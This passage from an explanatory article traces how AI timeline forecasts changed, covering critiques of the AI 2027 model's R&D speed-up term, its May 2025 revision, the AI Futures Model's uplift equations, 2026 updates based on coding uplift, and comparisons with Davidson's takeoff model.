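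The distinction answers the objection that the two terms are the same, but it doesn't show which of them caused METR's faster trend. Time horizons and dates alone can't show whether effective compute grew faster or each increase in it had a larger effect, and the statistical estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to settle the question.

By late 2025, the AI Futures Project agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for a superexponential trend. It said that it relied more on two conceptual arguments:

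- An AI that outperforms people on coding tasks of every length would probably have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build one with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.
- Planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes matter more in longer tasks, and these skills carry over from one long task to another. Later doublings may therefore be easier than earlier ones.

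Because of these arguments, the group said it should have given the superexponential trend more than a 45% chance. Johnson's objection removed one piece of evidence for the speed-up term, but the forecasters kept the term.

The first argument is more convincing about the distant future than about the years the forecast covers, because a trend could stay close to exponential for a long time and bend only as AI approached that level. The original write-up conceded that it was unclear how much infinite horizons implied about the range of tasks in question. titotal doubts the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than of year-long projects.

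Johnson and Lifland later spoke about the model and still disagreed on some points. Lifland revised it in May 2025 and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes, although Johnson did not necessarily endorse the result.

### The forecast without the speed-ups

Participants in the online exchange also disagreed about how much the intermediate speed-ups mattered. Johnson thought even engaged readers failed to see how strongly the speed-ups drove the result. One participant predicted that they made the superhuman coder arrive about 1.5 times as fast, so removing them would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. Rerunning the code without them gave March 2031.

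titotal reports a larger effect. In that rerun of Lifland's version of the second method, the median was four years later without the speed-ups, which would put it near the end of 2032.

A rough calculation with Lifland's central estimates shows how the results could differ so much. According to titotal, Lifland's median date for the near-ceiling RE-Bench score was about 1.8 years away, in early 2027. Adding 42.5 months at the 2024 pace gives the second half of 2030. If human research then slows from 2028 and compute growth from 2029, as the model assumes, the date moves to late 2032. The rerun that gave March 2031 is closer to the 2030 date, and titotal's is closer to the 2032 date. The gap may therefore come from how the runs treat the slowdowns, though adding central estimates only roughly approximates the full simulation.

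Some expected acceleration also remains when the formula is removed. In the second method, the median doubling time is about 3 months when AI systems reach the near-ceiling RE-Bench score, down from the 4.5 months assumed for March 2025. titotal objects that this drop applies even in runs supposed to have a constant doubling time. Johnson likewise argued that the model contained speed-ups beyond the explicit term.

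Lifland replied that the shorter doubling time would not change the overall result much, because most of the distance in this method comes from the other gaps. In his central estimates, those gaps do account for 24.5 of the 42.5 months. But the time-horizon gap is the largest single one, at 18 months, and it would grow to about 27 months if the doubling time were 4.5 months instead of 3.

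## How later timeline models changed the speed-up term

Lifland revised the AI 2027 model in May 2025, a month after its release, and the AI Futures Project replaced it in December. The most consequential change was to the AI R&D progress multiplier. In the original model, it multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress, so a multiplier of 2 doubled that pace for as long as it lasted. In the later versions, AI's help increases research effort instead, which raises the pace by less and for a shorter time.

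### The May 2025 revision

Lifland describes the new rule in an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. Under this rule, labour and compute combine into research effort, AI's help multiplies that effort, and each doubling of total effort to date brings the same amount of progress. Lifland notes that researcher Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model makes the same assumption.

This rule lengthens forecasts because the work AI adds also enlarges the total that has to double again. As the growth equations showed, a one-off doubling of effort soon loses most of its effect on the pace. AI help that keeps growing has a more lasting effect, but the pace still keeps falling further behind the multiplier.

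The table below applies both rules to the earlier example of a 60-month distance, with the multipliers from the published code. It assumes that human research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and that compute grows as it did in 2024. Lifland's simulation is more complex.

| Distance covered | Multiplier, and pace under the old rule | Pace under the new rule | Months so far, old rule | Months so far, new rule |
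|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.5 | 12 | 13 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.9 | 21 | 24 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 2.1 | 27 | 34 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 31 | 44 |

The two runs hardly differ in the first year. By the end, AI multiplies research effort by 8.5 but algorithms improve only 2.2 times as fast as in 2024, and the superhuman coder arrives about a year later.

Lifland measured the effect of each change on his median dates.

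| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks-and-gaps method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier acts on research effort, with diminishing returns | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Software share of progress becomes uncertain | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software share rises from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
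| New schedule for growth in labour | No change | 4 months later |
| New schedule for growth in compute | No change | 2 months later |
| Rate at which doublings shorten becomes uncertain | 1 month later | 1 month later |

Overall, the medians moved by 18 and 15 months. The separate effects don't add up exactly to these totals, because each comes from 5,000 random simulations and could be off by a month or two.

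Johnson's argument that research had slowed as a percentage of all progress was about the software share. Raising that share by five points brought the medians forward, probably because a larger share gives more weight to AI's speed-up of research, but only by one and three months. A bigger correction would matter more, but in these simulations the share mattered less than the rule for turning effort into progress.

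After the revision, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was February 2029 under the time-horizon method and March 2030 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The most likely year moved much less. It went from 2026 to 2027 under the time-horizon method, while 2027 and 2028 became about equally likely under benchmarks-and-gaps.

### What the forecasters conceded to titotal

The May revision still contained the faulty formula for the multiplier's intermediate values. Together, the May changes and the correction of that formula moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

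The AI Futures Project also accepted that its starting multiplier of 1.1 was too high for a forecast measured against 2024. It estimated that AI was already speeding up research by 3% to 8% that year.

The project rejected titotal's broader verdict that the model was bad. It argued that forecasters who leave out a factor such as AI's effect on research usually adjust for it by intuition, and that an explicit equation at least lets others inspect the adjustment. It also gave limited weight to how well the model reproduced past time horizons, because METR's early data points come from a different set of tasks.

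Another disagreement was over Johnson's objection, repeated by titotal, that the starting horizon doesn't affect when the superexponential trend reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take t / (1 − d) months.

The project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If horizons double in 5 months at the 15-minute mark and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then a doubling ten steps earlier, at about one second, should have taken 14 months. This makes the model consistent, but forecasters must know how doubling times change across the whole range of horizons, and METR's data cover only part of it.

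### How the AI Futures Model calculates AI's help

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the earlier model in December 2025, calculates the multiplier from the work that AI systems can do at each level of effective compute (AI Futures, 2025). It calls the multiplier AI software R&D uplift. The earlier model drew a curve between a guess about current AI tools and a guess about the superhuman coder. The new model's main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which must also be much faster and cheaper than people.

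The calculation has five steps:

1. **Coding labour.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. Extra coders also have diminishing returns: 100 times as many speed up coding about tenfold.
2. **Experiments.** Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run.
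3. **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Research effort equals taste multiplied by the output of step 2.
4. **Software efficiency.** Research effort improves efficiency, with diminishing returns.
5. **Effective compute.** Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how much coding and research AI can do next.

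In simplified form, step 2 is

X = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here X is the rate of experiments, C is experiment compute, L is coding labour and w is the weight on compute. Both inputs are already discounted for diminishing returns. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, and a negative ρ means that compute would limit the company's rate of experiments even if coding labour were unlimited. The forecasters are very unsure how soon this limit would bind. Their 90% interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from a factor of 2 to 201.

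Better taste avoids that limit because it gets more out of the same experiments. In the model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7.

Step 4 is the Jones equation with λ set to 1. A smaller λ is unnecessary because the model already accounts for diminishing returns from adding more labour and compute at once. Uplift affects progress through research effort, so a one-off rise in uplift speeds up progress by an amount that fades over time.

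In the model, the next doubling of the time horizon requires a certain number of orders of magnitude more effective compute, and each later doubling requires d times as many as the one before. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, so after eight doublings, the next requires about half as many orders of magnitude as the first. This decline is separate from AI's effect on research.

The model therefore combines several kinds of measure that were easy to confuse in the earlier dispute.

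| Quantity | Kind of measure | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Level | A reference year |
| Effective compute | Level | Training methods of a reference year |
| Research effort | Input at a given moment | None needed |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Growth rate of software efficiency | None needed |
| AI software R&D uplift | Multiplier | The same company without AI help |
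| Research taste | Multiplier | The median human researcher |
| Time horizon | Level, in human working time | None needed |

The growth rates of efficiency and training compute determine Johnson's percentage, the software share of progress. The percentage is not one of the main inputs, and it changes as the simulation runs.

### Why the forecast moved by three to five years

With Lifland's median settings, the original time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicts one in December 2031, about five years later than the original superexponential forecast. AI Futures considers that the fairer comparison because the new model's median case is also superexponential.

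About two of those five years come from AI having less effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives. Part of this reduced effect comes from the move to diminishing returns. The forecasters say they had not realised that the original model assumed exponential growth in efficiency would never get harder to sustain. The rest comes from lower estimates of the uplift provided by AI systems that precede the superhuman coder. The interpolation bug explains about half of that drop in uplift, and the other half reflects a deliberate choice in the original model that the forecasters now consider too optimistic.

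Early uplift matters so much because the company spends most of the forecast in that period. Correcting the interpolation therefore added eight months to the forecast in the earlier worked example, even though the superhuman coder's multiplier stayed the same.

Slower expected growth in compute and staff, the treatment of experiment compute as an input to research, and new estimates of other parameters each account for about one of the remaining three years. METR's 80% time horizon had also grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which accounts for 0.6 of a year. These figures compare the new model with the April 2025 original, so they include much of the change made in the May revision and can't be added to it.

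The project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. If rewriting an equation moves a forecast by several years, the next rewrite could move it again. Kokotajlo had the same worry about his own forecast. He lengthened it mainly because of the model's results, but still gave some weight to his feeling that automated coding was less than five years away.

The model is also sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the superexponential trend with an exponential one delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the shorter doubling time of about four months gives 2030.

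The new equations also weaken the feedback loop after AI has taken over all the research. Suppose research taste is the only thing that improves. In the median case, doubling effective compute raises AI's research taste by a factor of 1.19 but makes further progress 1.24 times as hard, so each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer than the last. In the original takeoff model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. The new estimate is uncertain, and in 38% of simulations each doubling still takes less time than the last.

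### Forecasts from the growth of uplift

The project shortened its forecasts in 2026. According to its April post, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was that METR's new set of tasks made recent growth in time horizons look faster.

By August, the forecasters preferred to estimate when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating coding uplift instead of time horizon. Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo had wondered whether it was one month or 100 years, a difference of ten doublings.

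It assumes that AI's contribution, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = T × log₂[(u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

T is the doubling time in months, u₀ is current uplift and u_AC is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians are T = 5, u₀ = 2 and u_AC = 20. AI's contribution, which is uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. With August 2026 as the starting point, the automated coder arrives around May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of his numbers.

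| Assumption | Months remaining | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Automated coder's uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The current level of uplift matters much more than the endpoint, since raising the endpoint from 20 to 32 adds only 0.7 of a doubling. Anthropic staff reported the fourfold figure in April 2026, while 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study that probably underestimated how much AI helped.

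It makes sense to measure changes in uplift minus one as percentages, because zero means that AI gives no help. But when uplift is close to 1, a small error in uplift causes a large percentage error in uplift minus one. The evidence for the doubling time starts in that range. Anthropic's surveys estimated uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and at 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings. The number of doublings would be 4.9 if the true starting uplift was 1.1, and 2.6 if it was 1.5.

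The two figures also come from different surveys. The earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. He argues that staff could consistently exaggerate their uplift without distorting its growth, but that is true only if they exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion each time.

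METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that a starting uplift of 2 could be too low, at least for that company. METR's central estimates imply that AI had made overall progress about 1.8 times as fast by October. Doubling coding speed would normally speed up overall progress much less, since coding is only part of research and research is only part of progress. If METR is right, either coding uplift was well above 2 or AI was contributing a lot to other research work.

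The full model uses the same estimates but allows the doubling time to shorten as automation spreads, and the growth of effective compute to change with AI's help. It can also be used to estimate when the automated coder will arrive from time horizons or from the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters combine these two methods with the uplift method, which they give the most weight.

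Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the methods share one model of research and the same people chose the settings. AI Futures acknowledges that the forecasters could have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his settings for it.

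Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, both lower than the probabilities from his version of the model. The forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a pause or government restrictions would make the real dates later. The project had not previously been clear about this assumption.

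The August version also corrected a form of double counting. The model had assumed that effective compute was growing only as fast as it would have with human researchers alone, then matched that rate to METR's trend, which was reasonable when AI gave little help. If AI has raised the growth of effective compute from 0.09 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a month, and time horizons double every four months, each doubling takes 0.40 orders of magnitude, but the old method would give 0.36. Dividing that estimate by the true growth rate gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, shorter than the four months the model was supposed to match.

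### Where Davidson's model puts AI's help

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired many of the AI Futures Project's choices, models AI's effect on research input instead of applying a multiplier directly to the pace of progress. As AI Futures describes it, the model divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate them. The share of tasks AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running AI together determine the total research input. A semi-endogenous growth equation then converts that input into software efficiency, so a lasting increase in AI's help raises the pace of progress by an amount that fades over time.

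In the simplest case, where people move to the remaining tasks and AI does its share without delay, automating a fraction f of the work multiplies research input by 1 / (1 − f). Automating 20% gives a multiplier of 1.25, 50% gives 2 and 90% gives 10. The multiplier therefore grows slowly at first and then steeply, much as in the rule Lifland had meant to use in AI 2027.

| Model | What AI's help changes | If AI doubles that quantity once and then improves no further |
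|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Pace of algorithmic progress | The pace stays doubled |
| AI 2027, May 2025 | Research effort | The pace doubles, then the gain fades |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labour and research taste | Doubling coding labour gives less than a doubling of pace, and the gain fades |
| Davidson's model | Input to software and hardware research | The pace rises, then the gain fades |

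Unlike the AI Futures Model, Davidson's model includes the effect of AI helping to design better chips. Lifland expects this effect to matter mostly after the automated coder arrives, because hardware takes longer to develop than software. The two models also differ in how they estimate the effective compute that advanced AI requires. Davidson starts from estimates based on the human brain, while the AI Futures Project extrapolates the performance of existing systems.

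The models also differ in what they measure once AI does all the research. Forethought's later paper, which Davidson co-wrote, converts better AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers, and the returns parameter r determines whether progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project prefers to track research taste, because a company short of compute gains little from more researchers but can still benefit from choosing better experiments.

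Epoch AI's GATE model, which shares the main structure of Davidson's, puts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median settings. Davidson's original settings gave 2040. Compute has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updating the settings moves his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.
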